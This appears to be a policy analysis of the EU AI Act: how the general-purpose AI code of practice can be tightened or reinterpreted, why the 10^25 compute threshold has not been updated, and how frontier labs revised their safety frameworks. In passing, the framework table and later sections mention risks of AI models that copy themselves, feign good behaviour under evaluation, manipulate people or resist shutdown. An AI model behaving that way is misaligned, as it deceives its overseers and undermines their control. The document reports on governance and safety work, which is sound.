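Suppose the AI Office wants every signatory to give outside testers eight weeks with a new model before releasing it. A developer that already does this will sign readily. A developer that allows two weeks has to weigh a six-week delay against the consequences of leaving the code, which are mostly paperwork, closer questioning and perhaps a larger fine if something goes wrong. It may well refuse, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company competing to release the best model, and a gap analysis is a small burden by comparison.

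No company has a similar reason to refuse a looser text, so the AI Office can relax the code easily but can tighten it only as far as the important signatories will accept. Stricter rules pass most easily when the companies already follow them. Companies can also copy xAI and drop a single chapter, which has fewer drawbacks for them than leaving altogether.

The Office still has power over a company that leaves the code. The Act's duties apply to everyone, so the company must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Office can find its methods inadequate. The Commission could also conclude from its monitoring that the old code no longer covers those duties. Having signed it would then help a company little, and the Commission could replace the code with common rules that bind all developers, including Meta and xAI. Developers might prefer a code they can influence to mandatory rules.

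How credible that threat is depends partly on how many staff the AI Office has. The New York Times put its safety unit at about 40 people. They could probably examine one departing company's methods in detail. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left at once, the unit would have to assess three different sets of safeguards without a common standard that the companies had accepted. So the developers have power mostly when they act together, and a company that leaves alone mainly draws attention to itself.

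It is also unclear what happens to a company that declines a new version but keeps its signature on the old one, and the FAQ doesn't cover this case. If the old signature still counted, the company would lose nothing by refusing, and the AI Office would have to supervise two codes at once. The Commission could prevent this by treating only the new text as adequate, but that would cancel a benefit that companies had signed up for, and some might leave the code in response.

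None of this has been tested yet. Meta and xAI made their choices a year before the AI Office could enforce the duties, when refusing carried little risk. The first attempt to tighten the code will show whether companies are less willing to refuse once the duties can be enforced.

### New readings of the old text

The AI Office can explain what the existing text means without collecting new signatures. According to the FAQ, it may issue guidance on concepts in the code. The Commission also published guidelines for developers of general-purpose models in the same month as the code, and it can revise them without signatures.

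Much of the interpretation now happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, and in March it discussed harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks the code covers, and forecasts of risk tiers.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which are part of the companies' own safety frameworks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks without a certain safeguard, and a competitor might then release an equally capable model without it. Under a marginal-risk clause, the first developer could consider dropping the safeguard too, on the argument that its own release would add little to the existing danger.

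If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told the Taskforce that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. In one meeting, the Office substantially limited an exception that companies had written for themselves. The published summaries don't settle what counts as exceptional or how much evidence a company needs, so the next developer that wants to use the clause will be able to argue over both.

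At the same meeting, the Office explained that analysing how people use a model can form part of the monitoring that the code requires after release. Such analysis can reveal behaviour that tests before release missed. Participants also discussed a copyright measure that commits signatories to publish information on their web crawlers and to notify affected rightsholders automatically when that information changes.

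Studies also add detail to the code. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy attitude to risk.

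The report interprets these measures much as a court would, from their wording, context and purpose. It then compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that ignores an item may have to explain why to the AI Office, and a cautious compliance department would probably rather comply.

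Some interpretations of the AI Act also affect who has to follow the code's stricter parts. Uuk reports that the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover AI agents. The Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools may determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model enters that class takes on the duties that the code's Safety and Security chapter explains, even though neither the Act nor the code has changed.

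By interpreting the existing code, the AI Office can respond within months to something that nobody foresaw in July 2025, whereas a new text might take most of a year. A company also can't stop a new interpretation by withholding its signature.

The drawback is that fewer people take part. Academics, artists and civil society groups could comment on all three drafts of the code, but the Taskforce is made up of signatories, so these groups apparently have no seat on it. They mostly learn of its discussions from short summaries. A rightsholder who finds an interpretation of the code too lenient therefore has to object afterwards, while a company on the Taskforce can object during the meeting.

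The Office can also only take interpretation so far. Signatories agreed to a specific text and can withdraw if they think the Office is reading new promises into it. An interpretation that goes well beyond the text would also be hard to defend in court. The Office can define "appropriate resources" more precisely, but adding the eight weeks of outside testing would probably require a new version of the code.

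### The code on AI-generated content

In June 2026 the Commission published another code of practice, on marking and labelling content made with AI. It supports duties in Article 50 of the AI Act that began to apply on 2 August, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the required marks.

The new code has one section for companies that provide generative AI systems and another for those that use them professionally. Providers promise to mark images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. Professional users promise to label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company can sign either section or both, but it can't pick individual commitments.

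This code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for text watermarks, which work by slightly influencing a model's choice of words. Some critics say watermarking must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to a Euractiv report summarised by Uuk. She said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major developers.

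It made sense to ask the companies, since they know how their models produce text and would have to build the watermarks. The discussion gave them a say in details that the Act leaves open. If a better method later works on passages of 50 words, the threshold will be too lenient, and changing it will presumably require a new text and new signatures.

The Commission asked companies to sign the code before it had assessed it, so their signatures were conditional on a positive assessment. Under the new procedure from the Digital Omnibus, the Commission consults the Board before deciding the result. The revised text of Article 50(7) on EUR-Lex also allows the Commission to adopt common rules by implementing act if it considers a marking code inadequate.

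Companies may have a stronger reason to stay in the marking and labelling code than in the one for general-purpose models. A developer that refuses the general-purpose code deals with one regulator, the AI Office. If a company doesn't sign the marking and labelling code, market surveillance authorities, often national bodies, judge whether its methods are adequate. Once the Commission has approved the code, a signatory can rely on it whichever authority is responsible. A company that withdrew over a stricter watermarking rule might have to defend its own method to several authorities, which could disagree.

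## Has the European Commission used its power to update the EU's thresholds?

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act under any of the powers the AI Act gives it, and the compute threshold is still 10^25 operations, the figure negotiators chose in 2023. A delegated act ought to be the quickest way to keep a number up to date, because it binds every developer, including those that haven't signed anything, and the Commission doesn't need a committee of engineers to agree on the wording.

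### How the Commission makes a delegated act

Commission officials write the draft and consult experts from the member states, who advise but don't vote. Article 97 requires this consultation to follow an agreement on better law-making that the EU institutions concluded in April 2016. The Commission usually also posts the draft online for four weeks of public comment.

The three months for objections start when the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of the adopted act. Neither can change the text, so if Parliament wanted a threshold of 3 × 10^25 and the Commission set it at 10^26, Parliament would have to reject the whole act and hope for a better one. Article 290 of the treaty requires a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority of the national governments, to reject an act. If both institutions say early that they won't object, the act can take effect before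 the three months are over.

An act adopted in the first week of December 2026 could therefore be in force by early March 2027, or by early June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Even if the drafting and consultation before adoption lasted a year, the whole process would take less than half as long as the first AI standard did.

Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, and two newer ones run from 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on the older powers by about the start of November 2028, nine months before they end. They then renew automatically for another five years, even if the Commission hasn't used them, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. If either institution revokes a power, the delegated acts already in force remain valid.

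### What the Commission may change

| Article | What the Commission may change or add |
|---|---|
| 6(6) and 6(7) | The conditions under which a system in a sensitive area escapes the high-risk class |
| 7(1) and 7(3) | The list of high-risk uses, which includes sorting job applications |
| 11(3) | The technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| 43(5) and 43(6) | The procedures for checking that a high-risk system complies |
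| 47(5) | The contents of the declaration in which a developer states that its system complies |
| 51(3) | The compute threshold, and benchmarks and indicators to go with it |
| 52(4) | The criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk |
| 53(5) and 53(6) | Methods for measuring quantities such as energy use, and the information that developers of general-purpose models must document |
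| 2(13), new in 2026 | Which AI Act requirements give way to equivalent product rules |
| 30(2), new in 2026 | Details of how governments notify the bodies that certify AI systems |

In its public FAQ, the European Commission gives the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold as examples of what it can change without new legislation. It must review the list every year. If it found that software for sorting CVs no longer posed a significant risk, it could remove that use from the list, and companies selling the software would no longer have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. Nothing suggests that the Commission is considering this.

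The Digital Omnibus added the power in Article 2(13) because some AI systems fall under two laws at once. An AI system built into a medical device, for example, has to meet both the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices. According to the preamble, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), the Commission may limit an AI Act requirement where a product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the products, requirements and conditions in the delegated act, which must not reduce the AI Act's protection.

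Deciding what is equivalent will take judgement. Suppose the rules for a diagnostic device required its maker to measure the overall error rate, while an AI standard also required separate rates for men and women. Officials who called the two equivalent would be settling the same kind of question as the one about accuracy in the CV sorter. The Commission could use its power over the compute threshold to cover more models or fewer, but it can use this power only to reduce what the AI Act requires of a company. The maker of the CV sorter can't benefit, because its software isn't part of a regulated product.

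### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council added one in their December 2023 provisional agreement, and an unofficial copy of that text on Algolia already contains both the 10^25 figure and the duty to amend it.

*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, quotes the Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to watch the newest models of 2023, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^25 operations. An American executive order of the same year used a figure ten times higher.

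Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". In EU law "shall" normally creates a duty, but the Commission decides when an update is necessary.

The legislators gave better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might make a change necessary, but they didn't tie the duty to a date or to an event such as the twentieth model passing the threshold. They also didn't say whether the number should go up or down. So a government that thinks the threshold is badly out of date can't easily point to a day when the Commission broke the law.

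### Two years of requests

France made an early request for the Commission to update the threshold, the criteria and the indicators. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, report that a French government paper dated 20 January 2025 called for the update by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. The request was part of a French list of requests for simplifying EU rules. Bertuzzi and Comte add that the French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral.

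That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a model that it said had cost a fraction of what its competitors spent. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who said developers had probably trained many models with more computation than the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The Commission evidently understood the problem by the spring of 2025. Regnier's first observation suggests raising the threshold, while his second suggests lowering it.

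Industry wanted the threshold raised. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommends 10^26, ideally before August 2025, on the grounds that the existing figure covers less capable models than the legislators intended.

By late July 2025, the Commission planned to inform national governments about updating the threshold at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 September, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, combined with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from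 its wider plans to simplify digital law, which made sense because it could change the threshold by itself.

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) published six expert reports that its Joint Research Centre had commissioned on how to classify general-purpose models. One dealt with training-compute thresholds, but the Commission did not follow the reports with a delegated act.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up a list of the secondary rules it wanted to work on that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises the list, which the news service MLex had seen in an internal note. A review of the compute threshold was a priority. The Commission had "de-prioritised" other items, including the criteria for systemic risk and the rules on reporting energy use, though it was unclear whether it had dropped them for the year.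 So the Commission intended to review the threshold but considered work on alternatives to it less urgent.

Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. He expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Governments and experts had asked for an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one.

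Parliament and the Council could also have changed the threshold in the summer of 2026, when they amended parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's online version of the law labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51, which contains the threshold, has no such label. In late November, the article still gave the threshold as 10^25.

The review may be under way without any public result. The first item on the February list, an implementing act on how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, seems to have reached only the draft stage by October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, with a maximum of ten years. If the Commission's first priority took more than eight months to reach that stage,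 a delay on the threshold isn't surprising.

A staff shortage can't be the whole explanation, because changing one number takes far less drafting than writing a code of enforcement procedure. The Commission probably also hesitates because it doesn't know whether to raise or lower the threshold. Any change would disappoint somebody and require a justification in the Official Journal, while leaving the threshold alone requires none. There is also a reasonable case for waiting, since frequent changes would remove much of the predictability that makes a compute threshold attractive.

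### What 10^25 operations meant in 2023 and what they mean now

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reach a given capability with about a sixth of the computation needed a year earlier.

If efficiency rose sixfold a year, it would increase by a factor of 6^3.5, or about 530, in the three and a half years from mid-2023 to December 2026. A model as capable as one that needed 10^25 operations in mid-2023 would then need roughly 1.9 × 10^22.

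That is less than a fifth of 10^23, the number of operations at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, summarises the rule as requiring more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language. The calculation would put the equally capable model below that threshold from early 2026. A developer could then reproduce the abilities that worried legislators in 2023 without meeting the usual test for even the basic duties on documentation and copyright.

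The result depends on several assumptions:

- The sixfold rate held steady until the end of 2026. At threefold a year, the same model would still need about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, which is just above the general-purpose mark.
- The gains apply to small training runs as much as to large ones. Some improvements may only pay off at a large scale, in which case small models would have gained less.
- Equal capability means equal benchmark scores. Two models with the same scores may differ in ways that matter for safety, such as how well they plan a long task.
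- The developer counts computation in the same way at both dates. Computation spent on synthetic data counts too, so a small model trained on a lot of it could have a much higher legal total.

The first two assumptions are the least certain, and I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The direction of change is much more certain than its rate. At any plausible rate, a threshold left unchanged for three and a half years marks a very different level of ability by the end.

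### Should the threshold go up or down?

The calculation suggests that a lower threshold, perhaps 2 × 10^22, would catch the same abilities as in 2023, but the Act isn't meant to cover a fixed level of ability. Its preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under that definition, a model that was among the best in 2023 drops out of the class as others overtake it, even if it can do just as much harm as before.

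If the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, the Commission needs to know how much computation they use. Heim and Koessler's figure of fourfold growth a year would imply a 128-fold rise over three and a half years, to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. By that measure, the increases that France, Germany and the industry paper proposed would have been modest.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, is strong evidence against that extrapolation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

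If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, as *Key concerns* recommended, the law would no longer have presumed that most of those models pose systemic risk. Some of them were among the most capable in the world. France and Germany wanted to spare smaller European companies, but the presumption would also have stopped applying to most models from one of the leading American developers.

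Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and Anthropic may not count operations as the EU does. It also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how far above 10^25 the models were. Still, if frontier models use less than ten times the current threshold, the Commission could not raise it much without excluding some of them.

In this light, the existing threshold looks better than its critics suggest. It probably covers too many models, but frontier models are the ones it most needs to cover. Applying the stricter rules unnecessarily creates extra work for a developer, whereas failing to apply them to a dangerous model puts the public at risk.

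### Proposals for a different measure

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think counting operations is a flawed test, wherever the threshold is set. They point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another and reproduces much of the other model's ability with far less computation. They also mention designs that send each input through only part of the network. Any compute threshold will therefore miss some risky models and include some harmless ones. They worry, too, that developers will stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and release a more error-prone model as a result.

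That last worry seems more realistic for a small company than for a leading developer, which would lose more from an inferior model than it would save in paperwork. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also oppose a loose test based on many factors, because they think the uncertainty would discourage innovation. To satisfy both objections, regulators would need a measure that is as clear as a number of operations but more closely tied to the actual danger.

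The industry paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* calls direct tests of capabilities the best metric in principle, but acknowledges that benchmarks go out of date quickly and that the field has no standard approach. It therefore proposes a capability test as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold.

An optional capability test corrects the compute threshold's mistakes only when they cost developers money. Suppose one company trains a mediocre model with 3 × 10^25 operations and another trains an excellent one with 5 × 10^24. The first company would choose the test and leave the stricter class. The second would rely on the compute threshold and never enter that class.

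The paper also recommends that the Commission stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, because developers can't easily tell how much of the data ends up in the final training set. This change could matter as much as moving the threshold. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 4 × 10^24 for synthetic data has a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold but would fall below it if the synthetic data didn't count. The difficulty is real, but the Commission could deal with it by accepting estimates.

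The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, repeat the presumption at 10^25 operations. Guidelines can explain how to count operations, but only a delegated act or a new law can change the number. The Commission could also use Article 51(3) to add benchmarks without changing the threshold, but it doesn't appear to have done this either. Adding benchmarks would address Regnier's point about DeepSeek and might suit developers with large but unremarkable models.

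### Designating a model by its capabilities

The Commission can regulate a powerful model that used little computation without waiting for a better threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, its access to tools, and how many people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

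The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but has to give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission confirms its decision, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Act therefore already contains a narrow version of the rebuttal that Bengio and others wanted. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

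These two procedures could in principle make up for a poor threshold, because the Commission could designate dangerous models below it and exempt harmless ones above it. But for each decision, the Commission must examine a particular model and defend the result against a company with good lawyers. This is manageable for a handful of models, but it would be much harder if efficiency keeps improving and dozens of small developers build models with abilities that once required 10^25 operations.

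As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model by this route. Pinsent Masons had thought the Commission was highly likely to at least consider DeepSeek, whether or not its model passed the threshold. European Commission rules also require a public list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but none seems to be available. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell which models the Commission regards as covered or whether developers have used the exception.

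The Commission may not have needed to designate any models, because the ones that worry it are all already above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this explanation, but it will become less plausible as small models become more capable.

### The missing rules on energy

The Commission has also not used a separate power, under Article 53(5), to specify how developers of general-purpose models measure the energy their models consume. Developers must document this consumption, and the power is meant to let outsiders compare and verify their figures.

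The method makes a large difference to the reported energy use. Suppose the chips in a final training run use 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity, cooling and other equipment use 4, and earlier experiments used 16. The developer could accurately report 20, 24 or 40 gigawatt-hours, depending on which of these it counted.

The legislators knew that AI's energy use was hard to measure. Euronews (2024) reported on the Commission's plan for a delegated act on AI's environmental impact. It quoted Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, who said of energy use in the earlier negotiations that "it was hardly possible to measure it". She also said the Commission was trying to find benchmarks.

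The code of practice came out before any such method existed, and its drafters made an exception for developers that lack some of the energy data. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exception contradicted the binding text of the Act and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

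Lagodinsky had first gone to the Commission, which replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate and would not amend individual parts. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains that he had also suggested approving the code by implementing act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the start of the inquiry to 19 February 2026, the same month the Commission put energy reporting among its lower priorities.

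The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the code, and how it would decide whether to approve the code by implementing act. The Digital Omnibus made the second question largely irrelevant in July by removing the approval step.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman can't order the Commission to adopt a delegated act, so the Commission still decides when to adopt one.

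As preparatory work, the Commission has paid for a study of how to measure energy use and emissions over the whole life of an AI model, including development and training, and consulted interested parties on it in 2026. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the results will feed into a possible measurement framework and perhaps an energy label for AI. Delay is easier to justify here than with the compute threshold, because the Commission has to develop a method before it can require one. For now, developers choose how to calculate their own figures, and the code lets them leave out some of the data.

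## How much of the detail do developers write for themselves?

Developers decide far more than how to count their electricity. Legislators left the details to a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the code leaves many of them to the companies. Each company that signs the Safety and Security chapter promises to write and follow its own rules on which abilities make a model too dangerous to release. The independent experts who drafted the code didn't specify those abilities.

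### What the code leaves to the company

A company sets out its rules in a safety framework. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the company must explain there when it will test a model, which levels of risk it distinguishes, what safeguards each level requires and when it expects to reach the next level. It must also explain who is responsible and how it will revise the framework.

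Most of the discretion comes from Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" and to justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories decide where each tier begins, but the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Every signatory has to cover four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

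Suppose one company requires its strongest safeguards once a model can break into a small firm's network unaided, and another waits until a model can shut down a national power grid. Both tiers are measurable and based on capabilities. A model that could do the first but not the second would trigger those safeguards only at the first company, and both companies could be following the code if they justified their choices well enough.

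Measure 4.2 then allows a signatory to develop or release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The rule is strict, but the company uses its own definition of "acceptable". The company also sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. The code exempts from the security requirements any model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

The code does limit these choices. A company must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. Its framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so tiers much laxer than other companies' would be hard to defend. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define the criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance when making a release decision.

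That protection may be weaker than it sounds. A company has to confirm its framework only two weeks before a model goes on the market, and it may update the document "as appropriate". If early tests suggested that a new model was about to cross a tier, the company could redefine the tier, as long as it recorded why.

### What the AI Office gets in return

In exchange for this freedom, signatories must give the AI Office a lot of information. They must send it the unredacted framework, and every later version, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Every 12 months, or sooner if something has undermined the framework, signatories must assess whether their rules are still adequate and disclose any times they broke them.

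The company also has to submit a report on each model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. For its most capable models, the company must normally submit a new version every six months.

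The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may accept it up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The company does not need the Office to approve the tiers before release.

The Office doesn't have to accept the company's judgement either. Following the code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the Office could decide that a company had kept to its own tiers but that the tiers were too lax. It doesn't appear to have done so publicly as of early December 2026.

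### How three companies have revised their rules

Some developers published safety frameworks before the code existed: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California now also requires large developers to publish them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that 12 companies had provisions for updating their policies, but only eight had conditions for halting development.

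The table below lists the most important revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog explaining most of the company's changes. Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI's first two versions, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page gives the dates of its four versions. The companies don't label their changes as tighter or looser, so the last column is an interpretation.

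| Version | Old rule | New rule | Company's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Repeat full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Repeat them after six months | The shorter interval made teams rush | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.0 | A model able to copy itself and operate unaided triggers stronger safeguards | That ability triggers only more testing and preparation | At the level first considered, it doesn't call for those safeguards | Looser |
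| Anthropic 2.0 | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold for it | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security needn't stop highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control | Security needn't stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Reduce risks to an acceptable level whatever rivals do | Carry out company plans; recommend stricter measures for the whole industry; publish risk reports | If careful developers pause, careless ones set the pace | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
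| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI's help with research counts if overall progress stays level | It doesn't count | The threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself | Looser |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Release "high" capability models with sufficient safeguards | Safety will depend more on real-world safeguards | Probably looser |
| OpenAI 2 | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Handle it through terms of service and monitoring | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Looser |
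| OpenAI 2 | No allowance for rivals | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a similar model without them | The rival has already raised the risk | Looser |
| OpenAI's separate legal framework, May 2026 | Manipulation outside the tracked risks | A section on harmful manipulation | To show how its practices match new legal requirements | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | No protocol for models that feign good behaviour | A protocol for detecting and monitoring them | To prepare before the risk arises | Tighter |
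| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No critical level for manipulation | A critical level for it | Models could change people's beliefs in high-stakes settings | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Critical levels only | "Tracked" levels as well in some areas | Apparently, to follow abilities before they become critical | Tighter |

Companies have tightened their rules mostly by adding risks to the list, and loosened them mostly by weakening what they must do once a model becomes dangerous. This is roughly what one would expect if they were responding to the burden of each commitment. A new threshold demands little while every model is far below it, but a promise to stop or to build expensive security becomes more of a burden as models get close.

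The same pattern would also appear if the companies were just learning. The first frameworks described safeguards for models that didn't exist yet, and some of those guesses were bound to look wrong later. In an October 2024 revision of its framework, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests. That may well be true, but the company would probably have said so even if it weren't.

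Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 is harder to judge. It came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal the model hardly mattered. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no release depended on the standard.

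OpenAI's move from "medium" to "high" is a smaller change than it seems. Its 2023 framework scored the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already have counted as medium. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised that safeguards on a high-capability model would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible but concluded that the framework isn't much of a commitment unless OpenAI says how sure it must be that the safeguards work, which it hadn't done.

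The history of persuasion as a risk category suggests that the code constrains companies somewhat. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi found the company's reason unconvincing, because the old "critical" level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

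Three months later, the final code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must cover. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices match California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI must cover the subject, but it still decides where the tiers for manipulation begin.

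Google DeepMind had already added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a few weeks after Google signed the code. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. The code may have prompted this addition too, although Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but said the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

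### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to its clause on rivals. The company must confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if a company that had never signed anything released a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still meet that condition. The AI Office limited marginal-risk clauses of this kind to exceptional circumstances in July 2026.

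Anthropic reached a similar position in a different way. Until February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It now separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, and writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It does not promise to delay in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it would decide at the time.

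*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defends this candour, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep. It also values the new risk reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Its main concern is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

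Google DeepMind's position on rivals seems milder. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That could become an argument for doing less, though it doesn't permit the company to do less.

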